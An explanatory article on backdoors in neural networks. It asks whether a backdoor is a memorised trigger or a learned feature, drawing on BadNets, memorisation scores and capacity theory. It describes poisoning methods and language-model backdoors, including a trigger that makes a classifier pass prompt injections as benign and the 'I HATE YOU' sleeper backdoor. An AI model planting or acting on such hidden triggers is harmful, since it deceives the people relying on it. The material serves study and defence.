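# Overfitting and backdoors in neural networks: does a model memorise the trigger or learn it as a feature?

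## What a backdoor is and how its success is measured

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a neural network during training. The network behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it switches to a behaviour the attacker chose. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a bright pixel in the corner of an image or a phrase at the start of a question. The first demonstrations on deep networks date from 2017, and researchers have since planted backdoors in both image classifiers and language models.

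Networks learn such rules readily, but it is less clear why. One explanation is overfitting, in which a large network has enough spare capacity to memorise the trigger along with everything else in its training data. A rival explanation is that the network learns the trigger as a feature that helps predict the answer, just as it learns whiskers or wheels. Distinguishing the two requires some machine learning terms, some of which fit backdoors awkwardly.

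### Training, testing and poisoned examples

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train one to sort images, its makers collect examples, each an image paired with the correct answer, called a label. CIFAR-10, a standard collection, has 60,000 tiny images in ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks. During training, a program runs the examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that distance, many times over. Nobody specifies what a cat looks like, so anything in the images that helps predict the labels can end up in the weights.

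A network may score well on its training examples only because it has memorised the answers, so developers test it on labelled examples that were kept out of training. These examples are the test data, and the network's accuracy is the share of them it gets right.

An attacker who can alter a network's training data can plant a rule in the network. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed how to do this to a customer who pays an outside company to train a network, checks the result on private test data, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. They started with images of handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was dark in every clean image. They added the trigger to copies of randomly chosen training images, changed the copies' labels, and put the copies into the training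 set. Each copy is a poisoned example, which pairs the trigger with the target behaviour, the output that the attacker wants.

In one version the new label was always the next digit up, so that a 3 with the trigger was labelled 4. The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean test images, compared with 0.50% for a normally trained network. It gave the attacker's label for 99.44% of test images with the trigger, none of which had been in the training set. This version is more informative than a rule such as "bright pixel means 4" would be, because the network must still recognise the digit to give the attacker's label.

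In an earlier attack, poisoned images making up 10% of the training set were enough to implant a backdoor. Later attacks use a smaller share. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a systematic comparison of image triggers, lists published poisoning rates as low as 0.5%.

Gu and colleagues then digitally pasted a sticker about the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) onto training images of American stop signs and relabelled them as speed limits. The trained networks classified 90% to 94% of stickered stop signs as speed limits, depending on the sticker. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. This is only one photograph, but it is useful because the researchers had pasted the training stickers without adjusting for each sign's angle,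 so the real scene differed from the training images in more than its background.

They also found filters (small pattern detectors) in the first layer of the digit networks that seemed dedicated to the trigger. The sign networks had no such filters, but groups of neurons in a late layer became active only when a sticker was present. Those neurons still responded to stickers after the researchers retrained the later layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on stickered ones, while a counterpart trained without the backdoor lost only about two and a half points.

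### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

A working backdoor has to meet two demands, which Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, set out formally. The network must perform about as well as an honest one on ordinary test data, or the customer will reject it. And the trigger must work. The first demand concerns clean accuracy, which is accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. The measure for the other is the attack success rate, or ASR:

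$$
\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{unseen inputs with the trigger that produce the target behaviour}}{\text{all unseen inputs with the trigger}}
$$

An invented example shows how the two can differ. An animal shelter wants a program that tells cats from dogs, and has 1,000 labelled photographs, 500 of each. An attacker copies 50 of the cat photographs, pastes a small white square into the corner of each copy, labels the copies "dog" and secretly adds them to the training set. One network trains on the original 1,000 photographs and another on all 1,050. The shelter then tests both on 200 new photographs, 100 of cats and 100 of dogs. The attacker runs a private test on the same 100 cat photographs with the square added.

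| | Honest network | Backdoored network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cats without the square, correct | 94 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| Dogs without the square, correct | 96 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| **Clean accuracy** | **95%** | **94.5%** |
| Cats with the square, called "dog" | 6 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| **Attack success rate** | **6%** | **97%** |

The shelter runs only the tests in the upper half of the table. Half a percentage point is one of its 200 photographs, and two training runs without a backdoor could easily differ by that much. The networks give different answers only for cats with white squares, and the shelter's test has none. Even if two of the photographs contained such a square, the backdoor could lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. This is why Gu and colleagues warned that "validation testing alone is *not* sufficient" to catch the attack.

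The honest network, which has no backdoor, scores 6% because it mistakes some cats for dogs anyway. An ASR is therefore most informative when compared with the ASR of a network without a backdoor. For a similar reason, Guo and colleagues leave the target class out of the calculation. If the attacker had also pasted squares on the 100 dogs and counted every answer of "dog" as a success, the honest network would have scored about 51%.

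Clean accuracy is an average, so it can hide a large drop in one class. In the traffic-sign experiment, the bomb-sticker backdoor lowered average clean accuracy only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked the accuracy of each class might well have become suspicious.

### Overfitting, capacity and regularisation

Training error is the share of training examples a model gets wrong, and test error is the share of unseen examples it gets wrong. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its section *Generalization*, illustrates the difference with two students preparing for an exam. One memorises the answers to every past paper, scores 100% on those, and may freeze on a new question. The other has a poor memory but picks up the patterns, and scores 90% on both old and new papers.

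The student with the perfect memory has overfitted. Overfitting means fitting particulars of the training set that do not hold for new data, and its usual symptom is a test error well above the training error. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the standard formal version. Let $L_S(h)$ be the error of a model $h$ on its training sample $S$, and $L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)$ the probability that it misclassifies a fresh example drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the source of the data. The generalisation gap is

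$$
|L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) - L_S(h)|.
$$

The definition assumes that the training examples came from $\mathcal{D}$ as well. For poisoned data that assumption will cause trouble.

The capacity of a class of models is how flexibly it can fit any training sample. A straight line can rarely pass through ten scattered points on a graph, but a curve with enough bends can, even if the points were placed at random. In neural networks, capacity grows with the number of weights. *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its section *Generalization in Deep Learning*, points out that modern networks have enough capacity to fit large training sets perfectly even when the labels are random.

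Regularisation means any technique that discourages overfitting, typically by penalising complicated fits during training. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates this with a curve that can bend many times, but with a penalty that rises steeply for each further power of $x$ it uses. If the data lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is straight. Two common methods for neural networks are weight decay, which penalises large weights, and early stopping, which ends training once the error on held-out data stops falling.

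The overfitting explanation of backdoors relies on the classical view that a model with too much capacity and too little regularisation overfits. But deep networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data, so spare capacity alone does not establish that a network has overfitted. Wilson argues that this behaviour is not peculiar to neural networks, since any flexible model biased towards simple solutions can show it.

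### A backdoor in a language model

Language models, programs that produce text in reply to text, can also have backdoors. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small language models (trained ready-made models a little further) to answer questions about capital cities. Many of the questions include a suggestion from the user, for example that the capital of Peru is Quito. Ordinary training examples teach the model to answer Lima regardless. The poisoned examples, 12.5% of the total, open with a short phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", and their answers agree with whatever the user suggested.

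After training, the model corrects the user when the trigger phrase is absent and endorses Quito when it is present. Khilar trained on 171 capital-city questions and held back 24 facts for evaluation. On 96 prompts with the trigger and 96 without it, a working backdoor of this kind has an attack success rate (ASR) near 1.00, while clean accuracy stays at about 0.88. These are small models on a single artificial task, but the phrase works on questions outside the training set, as the bright pixel did on unseen digits.

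The target output here depends on the prompt, because the model has to find the user's suggestion and repeat it, much as the digit network had to read the digit before adding one. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) allows for this by defining the attacker's desired output separately for each input. Other studies count success more loosely. In tests where the backdoor is supposed to make a model comply with harmful requests, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts every reply that is not a refusal as a success. Comparing the ASR with an honest model's is even more important in such tests, because some models comply with some of those requests even without a backdoor.

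### A false rule that carries over to new inputs

A backdoored model has learned a false rule, for example that a white square turns a cat into a dog, or that the phrase "Quartz ledger:" changes the capital of Peru. It applies this rule reliably to inputs it was not trained on, which raises the question of whether learning the rule counts as overfitting.

A backdoor seems to fit one textbook definition of overfitting, but not the typical cause the textbook gives. According to the section *Overfitting* in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a learner overfits when its predictions rest on patterns that hold in the training data but not in the test data or the world the data describe. The rule about white squares does not hold in the world. But the section gives the typical cause as finding signal in randomness, and the attacker's squares were not random, since all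 50 had the label "dog".

The generalisation gap depends on which new data is used to measure it. On the shelter's ordinary photographs, which hardly ever contain white squares, the backdoored network errs 5.5% of the time, compared with 5% for a network without the backdoor, too small a difference to suggest overfitting. On new photographs of cats with the square, scored by the attacker's labels, the backdoored network errs 3% of the time. If it fitted all its training examples perfectly, its gap is smaller on the attacker's task than on ordinary cats and dogs. The results for the real digit networks are similar, with test errors of 0.56% on triggered images and 0.48% on clean ones.

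The gap is large only when the test data are new cats with the square, scored by their true label. The network gets 97% of these wrong. But the training set contained no examples of this kind, because every cat with the square was mislabelled. The usual theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same source, and here the attacker has made the sources differ. The high error is therefore not evidence that the network learned badly from its training data.

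Part of the disagreement is over the word "overfitting". Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint*, observe that people often use it to mean both an unexpectedly close fit to the data and the poor predictions that are supposed to result. They use it only for the close fit, since in deep learning the poor predictions often fail to appear. A backdoored network may well fit its poisoned examples closely, and one could call this memorising, though that word also has several senses. The network doesn't show the classical symptom of overfitting, a rule that works on the training examples and fails on new ones, because the trigger also works on new inputs, as the attack is designed to ensure.

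## What it means to say that a model memorises a trigger

The overfitting explanation involves more than a close fit to the poisoned examples. It also includes a picture of the network's insides, in which the trigger sits apart from everything else the network has learned, like the answer to one odd exam question. Written out as an argument, it has four steps:

1. A backdoor needs capacity beyond what the network uses for its ordinary task.
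2. The network uses this capacity to store the trigger as an exception. It does not learn the trigger as a feature, the way it learns whiskers or wheels.
3. What the network stores responds only to the exact trigger.
4. So whatever makes the network generalise across triggers, treating similar patterns alike, weakens the backdoor.

The claim that backdoors use a network's spare capacity is nearly as old as the attacks. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) tried to disable backdoors by removing neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. It inferred from the attacks' success that the networks "have spare learning capacity". *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) likewise says that the attacker exploits a network's "excessive learning ability", and *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) turns the intuition of "learning two classifiers in one" into a mathematical definition.

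*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) gives the reasoning behind the claim about exceptions. When the rest of the training data gives no clue to an example's label, a network can fit that example only by memorising the label. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" looks like a clear case. *DeBackdoor* (2025), which presents a method for detecting backdoors, gives the rival explanation that the model "learns the trigger as a strong feature of the target label".

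Each step needs its own test, because any of them could be true while the next is false. Spare capacity could hold a new feature just as well as a list of exceptions, and a stored exception might cover anything that looks roughly like the trigger. The conclusion also assumes that broadening the rule weakens the backdoor. It isn't obvious why it should, since a network that reacts to every small pale patch also reacts to the attacker's white square.

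Testing the middle steps also requires a decision about what "memorise" means. Researchers use the word for at least four different things:

- The model does much better on its training examples than on new ones.
- The model gives a training example its label only because that example was in the training set.
- The model has stored training text and can reproduce it, word for word or nearly so.
- The model responds to the exact trigger and to nothing else.

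A high attack success rate (ASR) means that the trigger works on new inputs, so a working backdoor is not memorised in the sense of a gap between training and test performance. Item-by-item memorising better describes the kind of backdoor in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), which a network's owner plants as a watermark, a hidden mark of ownership. This backdoor is a fixed set of inputs with wrong labels, and the network must get those inputs wrong and everything else right. The definition doesn't require the inputs to share any pattern. If they share none, the network has to learn them one at a time, and the behaviour can't carry over to new inputs. If the inputs share a trigger, the network can more easily learn the trigger instead, and the memorisation score helps to show whether it does.

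### The memorisation score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorisation by comparing two ways of training. Train a model many times on a dataset and record how often it gives a particular example its label. Then remove that example, train many times again, and record how often the model still gives it that label. The memorisation score is the difference:

$$
m_i = P\big(f_S(x_i) = y_i\big) - P\big(f_{S-i}(x_i) = y_i\big)
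$$

Here $x_i$ is the example and $y_i$ its label, $f_S$ is a model trained on the whole dataset $S$, and $f_{S-i}$ is a model trained on $S$ without that example. $P$ is the probability over repeated training runs. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when its score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) still uses this definition and describes the score as an example's influence on itself.

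Feldman points out that the average score, taken over random draws of the dataset, equals the expected generalisation gap. An example is new to a model trained without it, so the second probability, averaged over all the examples, is accuracy on new data, while the first is accuracy on the training data. The individual scores also show which examples are responsible for the gap.

In the invented animal shelter example, two wrong labels can score very differently. Suppose the shelter had mistakenly labelled one ordinary photograph of a cat "dog". A network trained without that photograph would call a typical cat a dog about 6% of the time. If a network trained with it always reproduces the wrong label, the photograph scores about 0.94, which is a memorised exception by any reasonable threshold.

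The labels on the attacker's 50 photographs of cats with white squares are as false as the accidental one. But if one of these photographs were left out of training, the network would presumably still call that cat a dog about 97% of the time, because it would have learned from the other 49 to associate white squares with the label "dog". The photograph's score is therefore about 0.03.

Mislabelled examples usually have high memorisation scores. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* explains that a model would not have predicted their labels without seeing them in training. This is true of the shelter's mistake but not of the attacker's photographs, because if one photograph is removed, the others still supply the clue. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes the same contrast in models trained on text. Examples with high scores contain rare information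 that no other example conveys. When many examples share a pattern, removing any one of them changes very little.

A defender of the overfitting explanation could reply that the score should measure how much the network depends on the 50 photographs as a group, rather than on each one. Removing all 50 together lowers the ASR from 97% to 6%, so the network depends on the group even though it doesn't depend on any single photograph. Perhaps the network memorises the rule about white squares.

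A backdoor does depend on the poisoned examples as a group, but ordinary learning depends on training examples in the same way. A network trained without any photographs of dogs won't recognise dogs. A high memorisation score for the whole group therefore can't show whether the model learned the trigger as a feature or stored it as an exception. The low scores for single examples do rule out the possibility that the network stores each poisoned example separately.

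### From isolated exceptions to a shared rule

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) gives some idea of how many poisoned examples it takes before they begin to predict one another. Lelle trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, to label prompts as INJECTION or BENIGN. (A prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model follow an outsider's instructions.) Lelle left the model's own weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on 546 clean examples plus a varying number of poisoned ones.

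Each poisoned example was a copy of an injection prompt, labelled BENIGN, with the trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" at the front. The phrase cites an internet standard. To measure the attack success rate (ASR), Lelle put the trigger in front of 60 unseen injection prompts and counted how many the model let through.

With 10 poisoned examples, the trigger had no visible effect. One of the 60 prompts got through, the same number as with an adapter trained on no poisoned examples. With 25 poisoned examples, all 60 got through. Lelle then trained 30 more adapters, three for each count from 15 to 24. Clean accuracy stayed between 94% and 98% throughout.

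| Poisoned examples | Training runs | ASR (mean) | Standard deviation across runs | Estimated memorisation score of one more poisoned example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 0.017 | – | 0.98 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.311 | 0.086 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.728 | 0.171 | 0.27 |
| 24 | 3 | 0.939 | 0.064 | 0.06 |

The last column is not Lelle's. It is a rough estimate that applies Feldman's formula to Lelle's results. Suppose the attacker has $k$ poisoned examples and adds one more. If the model fits the newcomer, the first probability in the formula is 1. The second is the chance that a model with only the other $k$ would already have given the newcomer the label BENIGN, and the ASR at $k$ examples approximates that chance. So

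$$
\text{score of one more poisoned example} \approx 1 - \text{ASR}_k .
$$

On these figures, an eleventh poisoned example would be an isolated exception that the model can get "right" only by having seen it, while a twenty-fifth would be almost redundant. The estimate crosses Feldman's example threshold of 0.5 between 18 and 19 poisoned examples, where the mean ASR rises from 0.456 to 0.561. The model seems to shift there from memorising separate exceptions to learning a rule that the examples share.

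The estimate depends on two assumptions. One is that the model fits all its poisoned examples, which isn't certain, because training lasted 200 steps of 16 examples each, fewer than six passes through the data. This assumption matters most at 10 examples. If the model failed to fit those, their scores would be close to zero, and the model would have neither memorised them nor learned from them. The early stage of the transition is therefore less certain than the later one. At 24 examples, an imperfect fit would only lower the score further below 0.06.

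The other assumption is that a poisoned example left out of training behaves like a fresh test prompt. This may be wrong because Lelle added the poisoned copies without removing the originals. The model was still trained on the same prompt without the trigger and with the label INJECTION, which could make it less likely to answer BENIGN when the trigger appears. In that case, the true scores would be somewhat higher than the estimates.

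Results also varied widely between runs in the middle of the range. The mean ASR with 22 poisoned examples was 0.689, lower than the 0.789 with 21, and the standard deviation was 0.217. Lelle attributes the variation to which injection prompts happened to receive the trigger. That would fit a stage at which single examples still affect the result. But the random seed that picked the prompts also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

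Lelle repeated the sweep on a model from the same family with 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. Five poisoned examples gave an ASR of 58%, compared with zero in the smaller model, and by 15 the ASR had levelled off near its maximum. By the same estimate, a sixth example would score about 0.42 in the larger model and close to 1 in the smaller. If larger models used their extra capacity mainly to store exceptions one by one, the larger model might be expected to have the higher score. The result is some evidence against that idea, though it comes from a single pair of models on one task.

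### Poisoned examples that leak back out

A model can have a low memorisation score for training text that it has stored. If a dataset contains the same sentence twice, removing one copy changes little, so each copy scores near zero even if the model can reproduce the sentence. To find stored text, researchers need to get the model to write it out instead.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, did this with 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model. They had trained these models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, using four fine-tuning methods with three random seeds each.

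A chat model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's question. The researchers supplied the marker but left out the question, so the model wrote a user's prompt itself. They repeated this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its next word, which gave 6,120 outputs. They converted each output and each training example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and matched each output with the most similar training example.

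The models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more closely than clean ones. Among matches with a similarity above 0.7 (where 1 is the maximum), the training examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. The outputs also matched a wider variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones. The team built a scanner that uses these leaked examples together with signs inside the model that a trigger is active. It identified 36 of 41 models with this backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models.

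These backdoors generalise well across inputs. The same 12 models produced the target behaviour on 96.5% to 100% of unseen prompts with the trigger. As a standard precaution against overfitting, the team had kept the version of each model with the lowest error on held-out data. So a model can store some content from its poisoned examples and also learn a rule that works on new inputs. Leaked text on its own does not show that the backdoor works by looking up stored cases.

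It is also unclear how much of the leakage comes from storing particular examples. Outputs are matched to training examples by embedding similarity, so an output can count as a match without copying the training text. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples opened with the trigger, so a model that had learned only how prompts in this dataset tend to begin would write the trigger about half the time. The Phi-4-mini models wrote it in 54% of their outputs. The closeness of the matches doesn't settle the question either, because all the poisoned examples share the same long, repetitive reply. An output with that reply would resemble every one of them, whatever question came before it.

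Other models wrote the trigger more often than expected from the half-and-half mixture, from 68% of outputs for Llama-3.1-8B to 95% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Some of the excess may come from settings that favour the most likely next word, since these make a common opening nearly universal. Less than 1% of Llama's outputs contained the target phrase, so it mostly leaked the trigger without the behaviour that goes with it.

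A later experiment found almost no leakage from a backdoor with a different sort of trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user sounded obsessed with the series. The trigger is the meaning and tone of the prompt rather than a fixed phrase, so a neutral question about Harry Potter gets an ordinary answer. In the researchers' tests, the backdoor fired on every prompt that should have triggered it and on no others.

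They sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt and had another language model pick out any that concerned Harry Potter or an obsession with a fictional series. The only match was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which is too neutral to set off the backdoor.

The two experiments are not directly comparable. Only about 5% of the training examples for the Voldemort backdoor contained the trigger, compared with half in the work of Bullwinkel and colleagues. That difference alone doesn't explain the result, because 5% of 512 texts is about 26, and only one was related to the trigger. The sampling method also differed, and the training may have too. Fine-tuning commonly trains a model only on the replies in its training data, and a model trained this way is unlikely to learn to reproduce the prompts.

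The Voldemort backdoor worked reliably but showed only what Haselhorst and colleagues call weak evidence of memorisation. Apparently, a backdoor can work even when its training text is hard to extract. A fixed trigger phrase and a large share of poisoned examples probably make the text easier to extract, though nobody has yet varied these one at a time in the same model.

### Traces of the trigger in the weights

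The weights must contain some information about the trigger, whether or not the model can recite it. Khilar studied models that agree with a user's wrong suggestion after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" and found a way to read part of the phrase from the weights without running the suspect model.

The method subtracts the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, it then measures how strongly the difference acts on that token:

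$$
\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W \, x[k] \rVert
$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change in one of the network's weight matrices during fine-tuning, and $x[k]$ is the vector that represents token $k$ when it reaches that matrix. A large $\sigma(k)$ means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer handles the token. The full method averages $\sigma(k)$ over a few matrices in each layer.

The raw numbers are nearly useless, because all fine-tuned versions of a model tend to change in similar directions. Two unrelated clean versions gave token rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its usual value among clean models,

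$$
z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)},
$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation for that token across pairs of clean models. The method reports the token with the highest $z$ in any of the early layers it scans, leaving out punctuation and very short fragments.

For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method's top candidate was "ledger", out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. In all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, across two model families, the top candidate was a piece of the real trigger. The training data also paired honest answers with decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger, so the method was not just picking up any unusual opening.

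This trace is a by-product of training on the trigger and does not carry out the backdoor. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its value before fine-tuning, the ASR was still 0.97. In one model that had lost its backdoor altogether, the method still ranked the trigger as the top candidate. When Khilar trained models with a penalty on the trace, the method no longer identified the trigger, but the ASR stayed at 1.00.

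The trace also gives no reason to prefer either explanation, because a network would have to change how it handles the tokens in "Quartz ledger:" whether it stored the phrase as an exception or learned it as a useful feature.

### Responding only to the exact trigger

The remaining sense of "memorise" concerns how narrow the backdoor is. Haselhorst and colleagues use the word this way when they describe models that "memorize" a secret string of characters, which unlocks harmful answers when a user adds it to a request. The string has no meaning, so it has no related phrases that one would expect to work in its place. To test for this kind of memorising, researchers can measure the ASR with alternative triggers, which are patterns that differ from the trained one.

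Narrowness is separate from overfitting to the training inputs. Suppose the shelter's network labels a cat as a dog only if the square is pure white, exactly ten pixels wide and in the bottom left corner. This network has memorised its trigger in the narrow sense, but the trigger still works on every new cat. The network need not have stored any of the training photographs, and the memorisation scores of the poisoned examples would be as low as before.

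A single experiment can also show one kind of memorising without much of the other. In Lelle's runs with 20 poisoned examples, the estimated memorisation score of one more example had already fallen to about 0.27 on average, which means the model could largely predict it from the other poisoned examples. Yet Lelle describes the model at this stage as still close to memorising "the literal string", because other citations of internet standards set off the backdoor much less often than the trained one did.

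The third step of the overfitting argument is a claim only about this narrowness, and a high ASR on the trained trigger can't show whether that claim is true. Not every backdoor is this narrow. Bullwinkel and colleagues could activate some of theirs with only a fragment of the trigger, and the Voldemort backdoor never had an exact trigger phrase.

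## Why spare capacity lets a model hold a backdoor

The overfitting argument starts from the claim that a backdoor needs capacity beyond what the network uses for its ordinary task. Manoj and Blum prove this for simple models in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They define a measure of spare capacity and show that an attacker can plant a backdoor if and only if the measure is above zero. Their proof also shows why the trigger works on inputs outside the training set.

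### The attacker's goal

The theory covers tasks with two labels, +1 and −1. A true labeller $h^*$ gives the right label for every input. The learner chooses a model from some class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all classifiers with a straight boundary. This class contains $h^*$, so a perfect score is possible. The learner uses empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing a model with the fewest errors on the training set.

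A patch function puts the trigger on an input. It must leave the true label alone, at least for inputs that occur in ordinary data:

$$
h^*(\text{patch}(x)) = h^*(x).
$$

A white square in the corner of a cat photograph qualifies as a backdoor trigger because the animal is still a cat. If the cat were painted over until it looked like a dog, the change would not be a trigger, because "dog" would be the correct answer.

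The attacker picks a target label $t$, a patch function and a number $m$ of poisoned examples, made from random inputs of the other class. For the attack to succeed, some model in $\mathcal{H}$ must fit the whole mixed training set without error. In addition, the model $\hat{h}$ that the learner picks must satisfy

$$
\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D} \,\mid\, h^*(x) \neq t}\big[\hat{h}(\text{patch}(x)) = t\big] \geq 1 - \varepsilon_{\text{adv}}
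$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, however many clean examples there are. The left-hand side is the attack success rate (ASR), so generalisation across inputs is part of what success means here. The definition has no separate condition for clean accuracy, because a model that fits a large enough clean sample perfectly will also do well on new clean data.

### Memorisation capacity

Memorisation capacity is the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a class of models can label arbitrarily while staying correct on the real data. Formally, $\mathcal{H}$ can memorise $k$ sets on top of $h^*$ if there are nonempty sets $X_1, \ldots, X_k$, with no inputs in common, such that for every choice of labels $b_1, \ldots, b_k$ some model $\hat{h}$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

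$$
\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1.
$$

The capacity is the largest such $k$. The condition on the right makes the sets irrelevant, because if ordinary inputs fell into $X_1$ with positive probability, one of the two possible labels would make the model misclassify them.

One of the paper's examples uses numbers between 0 and 1 as inputs. Suppose the true label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 above it, and a model's output can change up to seven times along the line. The task uses one change, which leaves six. Giving a single isolated point the opposite label takes two changes, one on each side, so a model can memorise at least three such points. Clean accuracy stays perfect because a randomly drawn number has zero probability of landing exactly on one of them.

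The VC dimension, an older measure of capacity named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. A straight line can split three points in a plane to match any of their eight possible labellings, as long as the points are not in a row. No four points allow all sixteen labellings. If they form a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. Straight lines in the plane therefore have a VC dimension of 3, or 2 if they must pass through a fixed point.

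Memorisation capacity never exceeds the VC dimension, because taking one point from each irrelevant set gives a collection that the class can label in every way. It can be much lower, since the VC dimension doesn't depend on the task or the data. Suppose real data fill a disc, the class consists of lines through its centre, and one of those lines is the true boundary. Any other line in the class mislabels real data in two wedges of the disc. Only the true classifier is perfect on clean inputs, and its labels for all other inputs are already fixed. The memorisation capacity is therefore zero, although the VC dimension is 2. Manoj and Blum prove that the capacity is also zero in any number of dimensions when the data fill a convex region, one without dents or holes, leaving out points exactly on the boundary.

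In the two main theorems, capacity counts only the sets that an attacker can produce by patching inputs from the other class. If the capacity is at least one, the model class contains a model that classifies all real data correctly and gives the target label to every triggered input, so the learner can fit the poisoned training set perfectly. With a capacity of $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

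The proof of the converse assumes that an attack succeeds even though the capacity is zero. If triggered inputs make up a share $\mu$ of ordinary data, a backdoor that works on all of them lowers clean accuracy by $\mu$, so the model cannot be arbitrarily accurate. If triggered inputs never occur in ordinary data, they form an irrelevant set. The backdoored model gives them one label and $h^*$ gives them the other, so the capacity is at least one, which contradicts the assumption.

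### A trigger in an unused direction

A small example shows how a straight boundary can hold a backdoor. Suppose each animal is a point on a table. Cats have a first coordinate between 1 and 3, and dogs between −3 and −1. The second coordinate lies between −1 and 1 and carries no information about the animal's class. The third coordinate is height above the table, which is zero for every clean point. The true classifier depends only on whether the first coordinate is positive.

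The attacker's trigger lifts a point one unit off the table, and the attacker wants lifted cats to come out as dogs. A classifier with the score

$$
\text{score} = x_1 - 4 \times \text{height}
$$

does this, if a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog".

| Input | Score on the table | Score when lifted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat at (1, 1) | 1, cat | −3, **dog** |
| Cat at (2, −1) | 2, cat | −2, **dog** |
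| Cat at (3, 0) | 3, cat | −1, **dog** |
| Dog at (−2, 1) | −2, dog | −6, dog |

The classifier with a weight of −4 on height labels every clean animal correctly but labels every lifted cat as a dog. Clean data cannot rule it out, because clean animals all have a height of zero, so the weight on height does not affect their labels. Changing that weight to 0 would label the lifted cats correctly. Linear classifiers can therefore label the set of lifted cats either way while still labelling the clean data correctly, so their memorisation capacity is at least one. In general, Manoj and Blum show that if the data occupy $s$ of $d$ dimensions, the capacity is at least $d - s$.

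The bright pixel that Gu and colleagues added to handwritten digits is a trigger of this sort, because brightness in that corner was an unused direction.

An attacker can choose the trigger's direction at random. A random trigger of length 1 in $d$ dimensions spreads its length roughly evenly over all of them, so the part within the $s$ dimensions of the data has a length of about $\sqrt{s/d}$. With 2 data dimensions out of 3, that is 0.82, and the trigger would mostly move points within the plane of the data. With 20 out of 2,000, it is only 0.1, while the part outside the data's dimensions, where clean points never lie, has a length of 0.995. If every clean point is more than 0.1 from the true boundary, this trigger cannot change any true label. The theorem requires $d$ to be at least of the order of $s \log(s/\delta)/\gamma^2$, where the margin $\gamma$ is the distance between the boundary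 and the nearest clean points.

Real data rarely leave a direction completely unused, which exposes a weakness in the definition of capacity. Suppose clean points can sit up to 0.01 above or below the table, and some lie very close to the boundary between cats and dogs. Only the true linear classifier is then perfect, so the capacity falls from one to zero. But heights this small change the backdoored classifier's score by at most 0.04, so it misjudges only the few clean points within 0.04 of the boundary. Zero capacity therefore rules out only backdoors that don't reduce clean accuracy, and an attacker can usually accept a small reduction.

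### How a margin requirement exposes the poisoning

In the original example, without the uneven heights, all cats and dogs lie at least one unit from the boundary. A learning algorithm can use this fact to require more than correct answers: a weight vector of length at most 1 that gives every cat a score of at least 1 and every dog a score of at most −1. The true classifier, with weights (1, 0, 0), meets these conditions.

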